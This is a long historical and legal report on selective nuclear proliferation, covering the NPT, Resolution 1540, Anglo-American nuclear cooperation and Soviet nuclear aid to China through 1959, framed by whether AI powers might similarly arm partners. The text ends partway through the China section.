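# Selective proliferation: how great powers have armed allies and client states, and whether AI powers would do the same

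## Selective proliferation and the rules against spreading nuclear weapons

In selective proliferation, a state (the supplier) deliberately helps a chosen partner (the recipient) obtain a weapon or capability that the supplier tries to deny to others. The best-documented examples concern nuclear weapons. The United States has worked with Britain on the bomb, with one long interruption, since 1943. The Soviet Union helped China towards a bomb in the 1950s, the United States secretly helped France in the 1970s, and China helped Pakistan from 1976.

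Each of these suppliers also campaigned, at the time or later, against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States is the clearest example. It wrote the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union and made sure the text allowed its own help to Britain. American leaders still state their opposition to proliferation in general terms. "The president hates nuclear proliferation. I hate nuclear proliferation," Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025, in a remark that a Belfer Center report quoted with approval. A month later, Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) described an administration that wanted to keep adversaries such as Iran from having the bomb but was ambivalent about allies who might want one.

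The obvious explanation for selective proliferation is that governments worry less about the weapon than about who owns it, so they can accept a British bomb but not an Iranian one. American officials argued about this in the mid-1960s, after France and China had tested their first weapons. Dalton (2026) recounts in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* that some of them wanted exceptions for a few friends, whose bombs they thought either inevitable or useful. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 1965 that their case depended on two implausible assumptions. One was that Washington could control the spread as selectively as it liked. The other was that a country with commitments all over the world could stay out of any war large enough for its friends' nuclear weapons to matter.

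Dalton's own objection is that an ally would probably keep the bomb permanently, even if the friendship ended. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, a few years after Soviet aid had helped China get the bomb. Washington overlooked Pakistan's weapons programme in the 1980s because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and technology from that programme later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya. These examples suit his case, but Britain and France have remained American allies with nuclear weapons for more than sixty years. Dalton grants that their arsenals have posed fairly low risks to the United States, though he attributes this to their distance from the front line.

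The old argument for selective proliferation has returned. In November 2025 two University of Oklahoma professors, Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in favor of American allies having nuclear weapons. Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) attacked their case as unsound. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) think the case for selective nuclear proliferation "remains extremely weak", partly because its advocates ignore the difference between proliferation that Washington manages and proliferation that it doesn't. For *Friendly Proliferation*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities. It counted 21 as opponents of the idea, and 19 of the 42 thought that the outlook on it had become more positive over the past five or ten years.

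The experts disagreed on what "friendly proliferation" means, though most (32) had in mind an ally that builds an arsenal from scratch. CSIS also distinguishes an active American role, such as the secret help to France, from a passive one in which Washington neither helps nor strongly objects. Selective proliferation, as used here, covers only active help, so it includes Chinese help to Pakistan but not American tolerance of Pakistan's nuclear program in the 1980s.

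### What a state needs for a bomb

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon needs weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, a working design, and a means of delivery such as an aircraft or a missile. A supplier can help with any of these, but help with the uranium or plutonium usually matters most because it is the hardest to get.

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that can fuel a bomb. To make highly enriched uranium, in which that share is high enough for a bomb, a state must separate two nearly identical kinds of atom in a large industrial plant. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to produce it in a reactor and then extract it from dangerously radioactive spent fuel. Either way, the work takes years and a great deal of money, and the plants are hard to hide. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs,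 spent most of its budget on factories for uranium and plutonium and only a small part on the laboratory that designed the weapons.

A state with competent scientists can work towards a weapon design on its own, though a tested design from abroad saves time and reduces doubt about whether it will work. Missiles and aircraft are also hard to obtain, but many states buy or build them for other reasons. Without fissile material, neither a design nor a means of delivery gives a state a nuclear weapon.

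Diplomats worked from the same premise when they wrote the rules. According to a State Department record of talks about inspections, Soviet negotiators wanted the treaty to refer to nuclear "activities", and Foster answered that the materials were what could be used to make bombs. His wording prevailed, and the treaty's inspections cover "source or special fissionable material", which is roughly uranium, thorium, plutonium and whatever a state makes from them.

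A recipient also has a military reason to want help with the slow part. Dalton points out that a country trying to build a bomb faces several years in which its enemies have strong reason to stop it, as Israel did when it bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. He thinks the danger fades only when the country has an arsenal that could survive an attack, perhaps a hundred weapons or more. A supplier that provides material, or a plant to make it, shortens this dangerous period.

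The supplier's control after a transfer depends on what it gave. A shipment of uranium is a fixed quantity, but a plant keeps producing for as long as the recipient can run it. The recipient can also copy a design and pass the copy to a third party, which is known as retransfer.

### What the 1968 treaty forbids

The main legal barrier to selective proliferation is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes. States began to sign it on 1 July 1968, it took effect in March 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, including those, such as India,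 that tested a device later. The treaty binds only its members, and France and China did not join until 1992.

In Article I, each nuclear-weapon state makes two promises. The first is not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. The second is not to in any way "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or otherwise acquire such weapons or devices, or to gain control over them.

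Article II contains the matching promises of the non-nuclear-weapon states. They agree not to receive nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, from anyone. They also agree not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive any help in making them.

The ban on transfer covers more recipients than the ban on assistance. Shaker (1980), in *The nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the standard legal history, stresses that the words "any recipient whatsoever" allow no exceptions. They cover individuals, companies, international organisations and other nuclear powers, so the United States may not give a finished warhead even to Britain. The earlier American and Soviet drafts were narrower.

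Article I bans assistance only to states that lack the bomb, so it does not stop one recognised nuclear power from helping another to design, build or improve its weapons. Shaker cites official statements from the time to show that the drafters meant American help to Britain to continue. That help included secret information, nuclear material and non-nuclear parts of weapons, which is nearly everything short of an assembled warhead. India objected that such help could raise a less advanced nuclear power to the level of an advanced one. Japan held that the absence of a ban should not be taken as permission. Shaker agreed with the critics because such aid adds to existing arsenals.

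The NPT does not cover delivery systems. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear…*, reprints the answers that the United States gave its allies in April 1967, after long bargaining, and then showed to the Soviet side. The United States wrote that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". In the American reading, the treaty prohibited the transfer of bombs and warheads, but missiles and aircraft could go to any recipient as long as no warheads went with them. The United States also held that it could station its own nuclear weapons on allied soil if it kept control of them. Lawyers still dispute whether such arrangements, between the United States and its NATO allies and now between Russia and Belarus, are compatible with Articles I and II (Hood 2026).

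A nuclear power may lawfully give another nuclear power material, designs and missiles. Of these, a state without the bomb may lawfully receive only the missiles, and whether it may receive other nuclear help depends largely on the meaning of "assist". Shaker concedes that almost any nuclear trade is of some use to a weapons programme. Under the American interpretation, which Foster gave to the Senate, the test was the purpose of the work. A state would breach the treaty by building a prototype bomb or parts with no other use, but not by enriching uranium for a peaceful programme with inspectors present. A supplier can therefore lawfully sell a non-nuclear-weapon state the kind of plant that removes the bottleneck in making a bomb, so long as the purpose is peaceful and the recipient accepts inspection.

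The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 adds a further limit by forbidding its members to help any country, nuclear power or not, carry out tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate that this would limit American transfers to any country that tested, or proposed to test, in those places, and Shaker gives France as the example. But Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no promise by non-nuclear-weapon states not to help others get the bomb, so its wording would let a member without nuclear weapons help a country that had never joined. Egypt proposed an amendment in 1967 to close this gap. The United States and the Soviet Union refused it, but said they would regard any such help as a violation. Shaker calls the gap dangerous and the assurances no substitute for a rule. He had served on the Egyptian delegation to the talks, which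 may have sharpened his view, but the text does have the gap he describes.

### What Resolution 1540 adds

The treaty deals mainly with states, and by the early 2000s governments were at least as worried about terrorists. In a speech to the UN in 2003, President George W. Bush called for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, an American draft then circulated for months among the Security Council's five permanent members before the other ten saw it. The Council unanimously passed the final version, *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, on 28 April 2004.

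Resolution 1540 requires all states to refrain from "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things or to help with them, keep track of the relevant materials and guard them, and control their borders and exports. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. It doesn't define a terrorist (Datan 2005, *Security Council Resolution 1540*), and doesn't need to, because the ban covers an armed group that a government sponsors just as much as one that the government is hunting. However, a state that had formally enrolled a militia in its own forces could try to argue that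 the ban didn't cover it.

Resolution 1540 is in some ways much wider than the NPT. The Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every UN member, including states that never signed the NPT. The resolution also covers chemical and biological weapons, and missiles and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry any of the three kinds. Article I of the NPT bans giving nuclear weapons to anyone, but read literally, its ban on helping others build them covers only help to states. A nuclear power that taught an armed group to build a bomb might therefore not break the treaty. Resolution 1540 closes this gap by prohibiting both giving such a group a bomb and teaching it to build one.

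In another way the resolution is narrower, since it covers only non-state actors. It does not change whether one government may lawfully help another, and paragraph 5 rules out any reading that would alter rights and duties under the NPT or the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The five permanent members who negotiated the first draft are also the five recognised nuclear powers, and they gave up none of their freedom to help one another. Enforcement is also limited. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted soon afterwards that the resolution does not authorise the use of force, and that its effect would depend largely on whether a monitoring committee and willing states could get other countries to comply.

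### The question about AI

The same combination may soon appear in AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible institutions, discusses both a non-proliferation treaty for AI and an American-led partnership to develop advanced AI with allies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers weaker states and armed groups. It says that cheap drones already give them a reach that only major powers used to have, and that a new patron can now replace an old one at a fraction of the former cost. The question is whether rival AI powers, above all the United States and China, would give dangerous AI capabilities to their partners and proxies (armed groups that fight with a state's support but are not part of its forces) while condemning terrorist access to the same capabilities.

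The report first covers four nuclear cases in the order they began: Britain, China, France and Pakistan. It then discusses theories of why states help others get nuclear weapons, and the weapons that states have given to armed groups or kept from them. After that, it covers American and Chinese dealings in AI in 2025 and 2026, and what the two governments have so far agreed to forbid.

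## The United States and Britain, 1943 to today

Britain started a nuclear weapons project, code-named Tube Alloys, early in the Second World War. In August 1943 Winston Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt met in Quebec and agreed to merge it with the Manhattan Project, and many of Britain's best physicists moved to American laboratories. Although Britain was the junior partner, the Quebec Agreement barred each country from using the bomb against anyone else, or sharing the secret with a third party, without the other's consent. On 4 July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

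Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in a private note in 1944 that the partnership should continue after the war, but the note did not bind later presidents. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when a British representative raised the note that June, the Americans couldn't find their copy. In November President Harry Truman signed a promise of "full and effective" cooperation, but in practice the Americans shared only basic science.

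### The cut-off and the British bomb

In 1946 Congress wrote the break in nuclear cooperation with Britain into law. The Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, made it a crime to give foreigners "restricted data", the legal category for secrets about bomb design and fissile material. The act made no exception for allies, and the maximum penalty was death.

While Congress was debating the bill, police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union. In 1950 they arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had gone to the American bomb laboratory with the British team and had given Moscow far more than May had. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had sat on the committee overseeing the partnership, defected in 1951. These leaks came from spies acting without the British government's knowledge, and the secrets went to the country both governments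 most wanted to keep them from.

Britain decided to build a bomb alone. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* traces the decision partly to distrust of the United States, along with fear of the Soviet Union and a wish to remain a great power. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted about American use of the bomb, in a deal that let the Americans draw on uranium ore stockpiled in England. A year later Washington offered to set aside American-made bombs for Britain, with most of them stored in North America, if Britain cut back its own programme. The British refused to "depend on others for weapons of this supreme importance". They proposed a smaller cutback in exchange for American bombs, but opposition in Washington and the arrest of Fuchs ended that plan.

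Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, but the test did not persuade the United States to resume sharing nuclear information. Four weeks later the United States exploded the first true hydrogen device, and the joint congressional committee that supervised atomic energy saw little to gain from a partner who was still years behind.

President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and spent five years loosening it. In June 1954 the Defense Department asked Congress for authority to tell allies how atomic weapons are designed and made, according to *Designs of A-Weapons*, a news report in Papers Past. Donald Quarles, an assistant secretary, argued that the military could not help arm NATO without it. Congress granted less, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did let the administration share more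 information, and an agreement with Britain followed in 1955.

In 1956 the administration went further and agreed to share submarine reactor technology with Britain, and the committee objected. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, raised the dispute in a secret letter to Eisenhower that July. Anderson (1956) accepted that officials had relied in good faith on the Attorney General's legal opinion, but he read the 1954 act differently. With an election approaching, Eisenhower withdrew the offer.

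### Why Congress changed the law

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind, and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower within a week to propose that the two countries pool their resources. Macmillan flew to Washington later that month. On 8 November a British test at Christmas Island produced the thermonuclear explosion that earlier attempts had failed to produce.

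These two events weakened the case for secrecy. Congress had feared that careless British security would let American secrets reach Moscow, but Soviet scientists now seemed to be ahead already. Britain had made a hydrogen bomb without help, so sharing would not create a new nuclear power.

Some officials in the American government also supported sharing. The historian John Baylis describes a coalition of officials in both countries who wanted to get rid of the McMahon Act. British members of the group told him that it included significant numbers of American scientists, defence and intelligence officials, and politicians. He concedes that the Americans are hard to identify because the law had made collaboration a crime, so the claim rests largely on British memories.

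In December 1957 Eisenhower pressed congressional leaders for more freedom to cooperate with all the NATO allies, not just Britain. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, worried that special treatment for Britain would complicate relations with the others. Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the committee would knowingly let Britain have hydrogen bomb secrets. He advised a draft vague enough to give the president the authority without provoking a fight.

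At hearings in January 1958, committee members sharply questioned Quarles and Major General Herbert Loper, the Pentagon's atomic energy official, about the spread of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (1958), a group formed by veterans of the Manhattan Project, warned that the original bill could spread nuclear weapons to more and more countries, and that each new owner would make the stalemate with the Soviet Union more precarious. Yet the federation accepted sharing with Britain as a special and reasonable case.

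Congress wrote much the same distinction into the law. The United States could share weapon design information, nuclear material for weapons and non-nuclear weapon parts only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Anderson got the condition extended to the non-nuclear parts to prevent the export of what he called a do-it-yourself atomic bomb kit. Senators established in debate that only Britain qualified at the time. The committee wrote in its report that a few test explosions would not be enough for another country to qualify. The country would need its own laboratories, factories and test site, and the ability to make a variety of weapons.

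The wording did not name Britain, which spared Washington from telling the other allies that they ranked lower, and it limited the most sensitive help to a country that already had the bomb. But it also gave allies an incentive to build warheads, since they now had to do so before they could get American help with them. This mattered most to France, which was working on its first bomb. Some senators objected that a later government might apply the phrase loosely, since the law did not define it.

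A second safeguard won over several doubters. Any military agreement had to be before Congress for sixty days, and the two houses could veto it by a joint vote. James Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, recalls House members asking how they would learn enough to use this veto when the details were secret. The committee promised to keep them informed.

Eisenhower signed the change into law on 2 July 1958. Dulles and a British diplomat, Samuel Hood, signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Its preamble repeats the law's wording in stating that both countries "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

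The other allies got much less, and Britain's terms were not extended to them. Within a year the administration had signed narrower pacts with Canada, France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and Turkey. The pact with Canada, which the Government of Canada publishes, rules out any transfer of "non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons", which Britain could now receive. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1959) reported that William Davidon, a physicist, testified for the federation against this round of agreements, including Britain's. When the administration proposed a further agreement with France in 1961, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard that it resembled those with West Germany, Italy and others.

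### What each side could hand over

The UK government's *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1958) divides the information to be shared into two tiers. The lower tier covers what allies need to fight alongside each other: defence plans, training, estimates of enemy weapons, and missiles and aircraft that fit the warheads. The upper tier covers secrets that would improve the recipient's ability to design, develop and make atomic weapons, and the country that holds such a secret decides whether sharing it is necessary. The agreement also provides for the sale of one complete submarine reactor with fuel for ten years, but rules out the transfer of finished weapons.

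An amendment in May 1959 allowed Britain to receive non-nuclear components of weapons, along with plutonium, highly enriched uranium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes warheads more powerful. About half of any tritium stock decays every twelve years, so a country that uses it needs a continuing supply.

Weapon designers from the two countries met in Washington in August 1958. The Americans described nine of their designs and the British seven. Macmillan wrote in his diary that the Americans had expected the exchange to be "all give" but found Britain as advanced as they were, or more advanced, in some respects. He had an interest in believing this, but the Atomic Energy Commission also told Congress that certain British advances would benefit the United States. The gains were still uneven. John Corner, a British scientist, estimated that his side gained two years of knowledge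 from these meetings.

The British soon used that knowledge to adapt the American W28 warhead for British manufacture, and called the result Red Snow. It was lighter than Green Grass, the British warhead it replaced, and used much less fissile material. A Yellow Sun bomb cost £1.2 million with Green Grass and £500,000 with Red Snow.

Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium to the United States and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. Much of the uranium fuelled submarines. Members of the congressional committee had suspected a subsidy to Britain, because under an early plan the United States would have paid $30 a gram for plutonium that cost Britain $12 to make.

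The United States kept several controls over what it shared. Each side shares only what it judges to be in the interest of its own security. The recipient may use what it gets only for defence plans in both countries' interest, and may not pass it on without permission. According to a 1974 CIA assessment, much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology came from the United States, so Britain could not legitimately pass it on. *Anglo-American Nuclear Weapons Cooperation After the Nassau Conference* mentions British officials in the 1960s who hoped to cooperate with France on nuclear weapons. Because they could not share American technology without permission, they had little of value to offer.

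Britain registered the agreement with the United Nations in 1959, so it was public, although its working details were not. The British government later said it withheld some of them because they "might well assist proliferation".

### Skybolt, Polaris and Trident

The 1958 agreement covered warheads and reactors, but Britain still needed a way to deliver the warheads. It had cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. In 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because the United States no longer needed it, which left Britain without a replacement.

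John F. Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas in December 1962. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles, which are launched from submerged submarines, and Britain was to build the submarines and warheads. Macmillan agreed to assign the force to NATO except when his government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement on 6 April 1963. Stoddart, in *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision*, treats the agreement as extending to missiles the arrangements that already covered warheads and materials.

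The Nassau terms did not clearly keep British submarines out of the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with crews of mixed nationality that Washington was promoting. Successive Conservative governments worked to block the American plans, and the fleet never came into being. *Anglo-American Nuclear Weapons Cooperation After the Nassau Conference* concludes that Kennedy saw political value in the British force, within the alliance and towards Moscow, but no significance in the force itself.

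Britain replaced Polaris with Trident on similar terms. Margaret Thatcher's government arranged the purchase in 1980 and switched to a newer version of the missile in 1982. Britain builds and owns its four submarines and makes the warheads at Aldermaston in southern England. It has paid for the right to a number of missiles, usually given as 58, but does not own specific ones. Its submarines collect missiles from a pool that the US Navy keeps at Kings Bay, Georgia, and return them there for servicing.

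Britain makes the warheads, but the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that most of the money for developing and producing them had gone to the United States for special materials, components and services. There is evidence that the design resembles the American W76, and may be based on it.

Only the prime minister can authorise a British launch, and the crew needs no American code or consent. But from the late 1950s the Royal Air Force, and later the British army in Germany, also had American warheads that stayed in American custody until the United States released them. *A matter of joint decision*, a study based on declassified documents, describes the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, which set out how the two governments would consult before using these warheads or American nuclear forces based in Britain. Britain gave up the last American warheads in the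 early 1990s.

### Dependence, and the end of the expiry date

Britain therefore accepted in 1963 much of what it had refused in 1949. The one large difference was that British forces would hold the weapons and a British prime minister would decide whether to use them. Washington cannot stop a launch, but it can stop servicing the missiles. Britain has no plant of its own to do that work, so its force would then decay over time.

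The dependence grew as Britain gave up capabilities that American help made redundant. It stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in the early 1960s and moved its nuclear tests to Nevada, where it carried out 24 between 1962 and 1991. When President George H. W. Bush halted testing there in October 1992, Britain had no site of its own to fall back on. This is the closest thing in the record to a demonstration of what the dependence means, because Britain lost access to its test site through a change in American policy, without any quarrel between the two countries.

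Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) points out that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958, though Britain has kept a nuclear force through every change of government in both countries. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* makes the official case that cooperation has significantly reduced costs while leaving Britain with an "operationally independent nuclear deterrent". The word "operationally" limits the claim to firing the weapons and leaves out their upkeep. BASIC, a London think tank on nuclear policy, counts benefits for both countries in its *Mutual Defence Agreement* but also sees an "uneven power structure" fixed in law.

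In July 2024 the two governments removed the agreement's expiry date, which applied only to Article III bis, on transfers of nuclear materials and equipment. They had repeatedly extended that article. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) deletes the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout it. The amendment also makes cooperation on naval reactors reciprocal, so Britain can now supply reactor technology to the United States. Under the 1958 text, the agreement as a whole stays in force until both governments agree to end it, although either could withdraw from the information exchange at set intervals with a year's notice. Many critics nevertheless took the 2024 change to mean that the whole treaty had been due to lapse every ten years. Progressive International (2024), a left-wing network,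 described such a "sunset clause" and said Britain's arsenal would now be "permanently dependent" on the United States.

The deleted date had been useful to critics because each renewal gave Parliament an occasion to look at the arrangement. Beyond Nuclear International's *Poodles and puppet masters* (2024) quotes David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group, who called the change an attempt to put the agreement "beyond democratic accountability in perpetuity". Parliament's opportunity for scrutiny was already weak, since the amendment would pass automatically unless either house objected by 23 October. The Lords debated it, but the Commons did not. It took effect on 14 November, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

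The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that seven members of Parliament had asked for a debate, arguing that the extension violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Ministry of Defence answered that the agreement does not provide for the transfer of weapons or of control over them. That is a good answer under Article I, which, between recognised nuclear powers, forbids only such transfers. It is a weaker answer under Article VI, in which all the treaty's members promise to pursue nuclear disarmament, because the two governments have now agreed to help improve each other's weapons with no end date.

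## The Soviet Union and China, 1954 to 1960

In October 1954, a few weeks after Congress slightly loosened the American ban on nuclear help to Britain, Mao Zedong asked the Soviet Union to help China with nuclear weapons. The request surprised Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, who was visiting Beijing. He answered that Soviet weapons already protected China and that the country needed its money for economic development. But he offered a small research reactor for training and physics experiments.

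In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) use Chinese and Russian archives, memoirs and interviews with participants to trace Soviet nuclear aid to China until the last Soviet nuclear specialists left in August 1960.

In 1950 Joseph Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet nuclear test and indicated that such weapons could protect China too, but he shared no nuclear secrets. Shen and Xia think the film strengthened Mao's wish for his own bomb. American nuclear threats during the Korean War, and over Taiwan in 1954 and 1955, gave him another reason to want one.

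### Help with peaceful research

On 15 January 1955 the Chinese party leadership approved a nuclear weapons programme. Two days later the Soviet government announced that it would help China and several East European countries with the peaceful use of atomic energy. Under an agreement of 20 January, Soviet geologists helped China look for uranium, and China was to sell its surplus uranium to the Soviet Union. In April the Soviet Union promised China a research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, along with fuel, documents and training. In 1956 the socialist countries founded a joint nuclear institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where many leading Chinese physicists worked. China paid a fifth of the institute's costs.

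Moscow kept military matters out of the documents it handed over, but it must have had little doubt that China wanted a bomb. Ivan Arkhipov, who led the Soviet specialists in China, recalled that the Chinese repeatedly said their main aim was to learn how to extract material for one. The Soviet side did not respond. In August 1956 it agreed to help China build an atomic energy industry, and a year later Chinese officials were writing to Moscow about what should come after "the production of enriched uranium and plutonium". Moscow thus began helping with the hardest part of making a bomb, under a peaceful label, before it had agreed to help with a weapon.

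Khrushchev's government was more reluctant to help with missiles, which were harder to present as peaceful. When China asked in August 1956 for full help with a missile programme, Moscow offered teaching materials, some instructors and university places for 50 Chinese students. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese programme, was "very disappointed". In March 1957 Moscow added two sample R-1 missiles, based on the German V-2 of the Second World War. China agreed to pay the costs and keep the help secret.

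### The accord of October 1957

In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him and had them expelled from the party's Central Committee. He still had enemies and wanted the backing of other communist parties. On 5 July he sent Anastas Mikoyan, a vice premier, to China to ask for Mao's views, and Mao supported him. Nie had asked Arkhipov in June about Soviet help with modern weapons, and Arkhipov had replied that he would have to wait for instructions. On 22 July Arkhipov told Nie that the Soviet government was willing to help.

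Nie took a delegation of more than 40 people to Moscow in September, and on 15 October the two governments signed the New Technology for National Defense Agreement. The Soviet Union promised:

- a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints
- industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride, the gas on which the plant would run
- sample missiles with technical documents, and specialists to help produce them
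- help with designing a test site and training people to carry out a nuclear test

Mikhail Pervukhin, the Soviet official in charge of the talks, told Nie that his country had never offered such an agreement before. But the Soviet Union refused to share nuclear-powered submarine technology.

The Chinese would have liked finished weapons. The historian Austin Jersild translated transcripts of that autumn's talks for the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*. In them, a Chinese staff officer says that the "best alternative" would be for Moscow simply to provide a guided missile able to carry an atomic bomb. Much of the rest of the transcripts concerns the quality of Soviet blueprints, the training of technicians and who would pay.

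### What arrived and what did not

A supplementary agreement of September 1958 set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for the industrial projects. Deliveries by August 1960 were roughly as follows.

| Form of help | What China had received by August 1960 |
|---|---|
| Uranium prospecting and mining | Soviet geologists and equipment |
| Research reactor and cyclotron | Both, in use near Beijing since 1958 |
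| Training | Training in nuclear engineering and design for some 260 people, besides the physicists at Dubna |
| Uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou | A basically complete main plant |
| Plutonium reactor at Jiuquan | Foundations |
| Plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel | Nothing |
| Missiles | R-2 ballistic missiles, which the Soviet army had retired, and newer anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles |
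| Bomb design | Lectures on a Soviet bomb of 1951 |
| Sample bomb and blueprints | Nothing |

Soviet specialists mattered as much as the equipment. They chose sites, drew up the key designs, installed machinery and taught Chinese technicians to run it. A former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000 of them in the ministry that ran the nuclear industry, but the figure in Russian sources is 640 for the whole programme. Soviet crews arrived with the R-2 missiles, and by July 1958 they and their first Chinese pupils had trained 1,357 soldiers.

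Moscow limited what its specialists could tell China. In the summer of 1958 a group from Arzamas-16, the secret Soviet weapons laboratory, lectured in Beijing on the bomb's physics, its casing and the explosive charge that sets it off. Each lecturer could discuss only his own part of the 1951 design, and Soviet leaders had turned down a proposal to share a more advanced one. Other specialists received no clear instructions and, afraid of punishment, repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Aleksandr Savel'ev, a general who taught missile crews, had orders to lecture only on equipment that China already had. Nie concluded that the Soviet Union wanted China to copy its outdated weapons and stay well behind.

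Soviet help with the enrichment plant at Lanzhou is harder to judge. The plant pushed uranium hexafluoride gas through a series of porous barriers. Molecules with the lighter uranium-235 pass slightly more easily, so each stage raises the uranium-235 share a little. Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng (2009), two scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology, found that Moscow did not transfer its advanced technology for the plant or for the barrier. But Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, points to Soviet testimony that the diffusion machines did arrive. He also notes that a photograph in the official Chinese history closely resembles the Soviet model. That history generally plays down Soviet help, yet it describes the plant as basically complete when the help stopped. Both findings can be true if China received working machines without the knowledge needed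 to make them.

### The sample bomb that never left

On 24 April 1958 Khrushchev wrote to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that a Soviet commission would quickly arrange delivery of the sample bomb. That August Chinese artillery began to shell the nearby island of Jinmen, which the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. Mao had not consulted Moscow, and Khrushchev had not known the crisis was coming. The United States backed the Nationalists, and Khrushchev publicly promised to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons.

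A smaller quarrel over an American-made Sidewinder missile strained relations further. The missile fell in China without exploding during air fighting over the coast, and Soviet advisers asked to examine it. The Chinese first ignored the request, then said they were studying the missile themselves. When they handed it over months later, its infrared sensor, the part Moscow most wanted, was missing. Khrushchev had meanwhile withdrawn an offer of technical material on the R-12, a much newer missile than the R-2.

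At this point Soviet officials delayed the sample bomb but did not cancel it. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it, then found fault with the storeroom's security. The Chinese improved the security and Soviet inspectors approved the storeroom, but the bomb still did not arrive. According to an oral history that a Russian journal published in 1996, the sample sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send or unload it.

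The Soviet Central Committee answered in a letter dated 20 June 1959, which an embassy official gave to Zhou six days later. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were in Geneva negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. If Western governments learned that Moscow was giving China a sample weapon, the committee wrote, they might wreck the talks. It proposed to revisit the matter in about two years. It argued that China would need at least that long to produce material for a bomb and had no use for the design data before then.

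The committee also wrote that Soviet experts should concentrate on helping China build the industry to produce the material. Moscow was withholding the design but continuing its help with the factories, which China would have found harder to replace than the design. Soviet leaders seem to have meant the letter as a warning. They had agreed in February to sell China naval vessels and missiles, with licences to make them, and they sent more weapons specialists that September.

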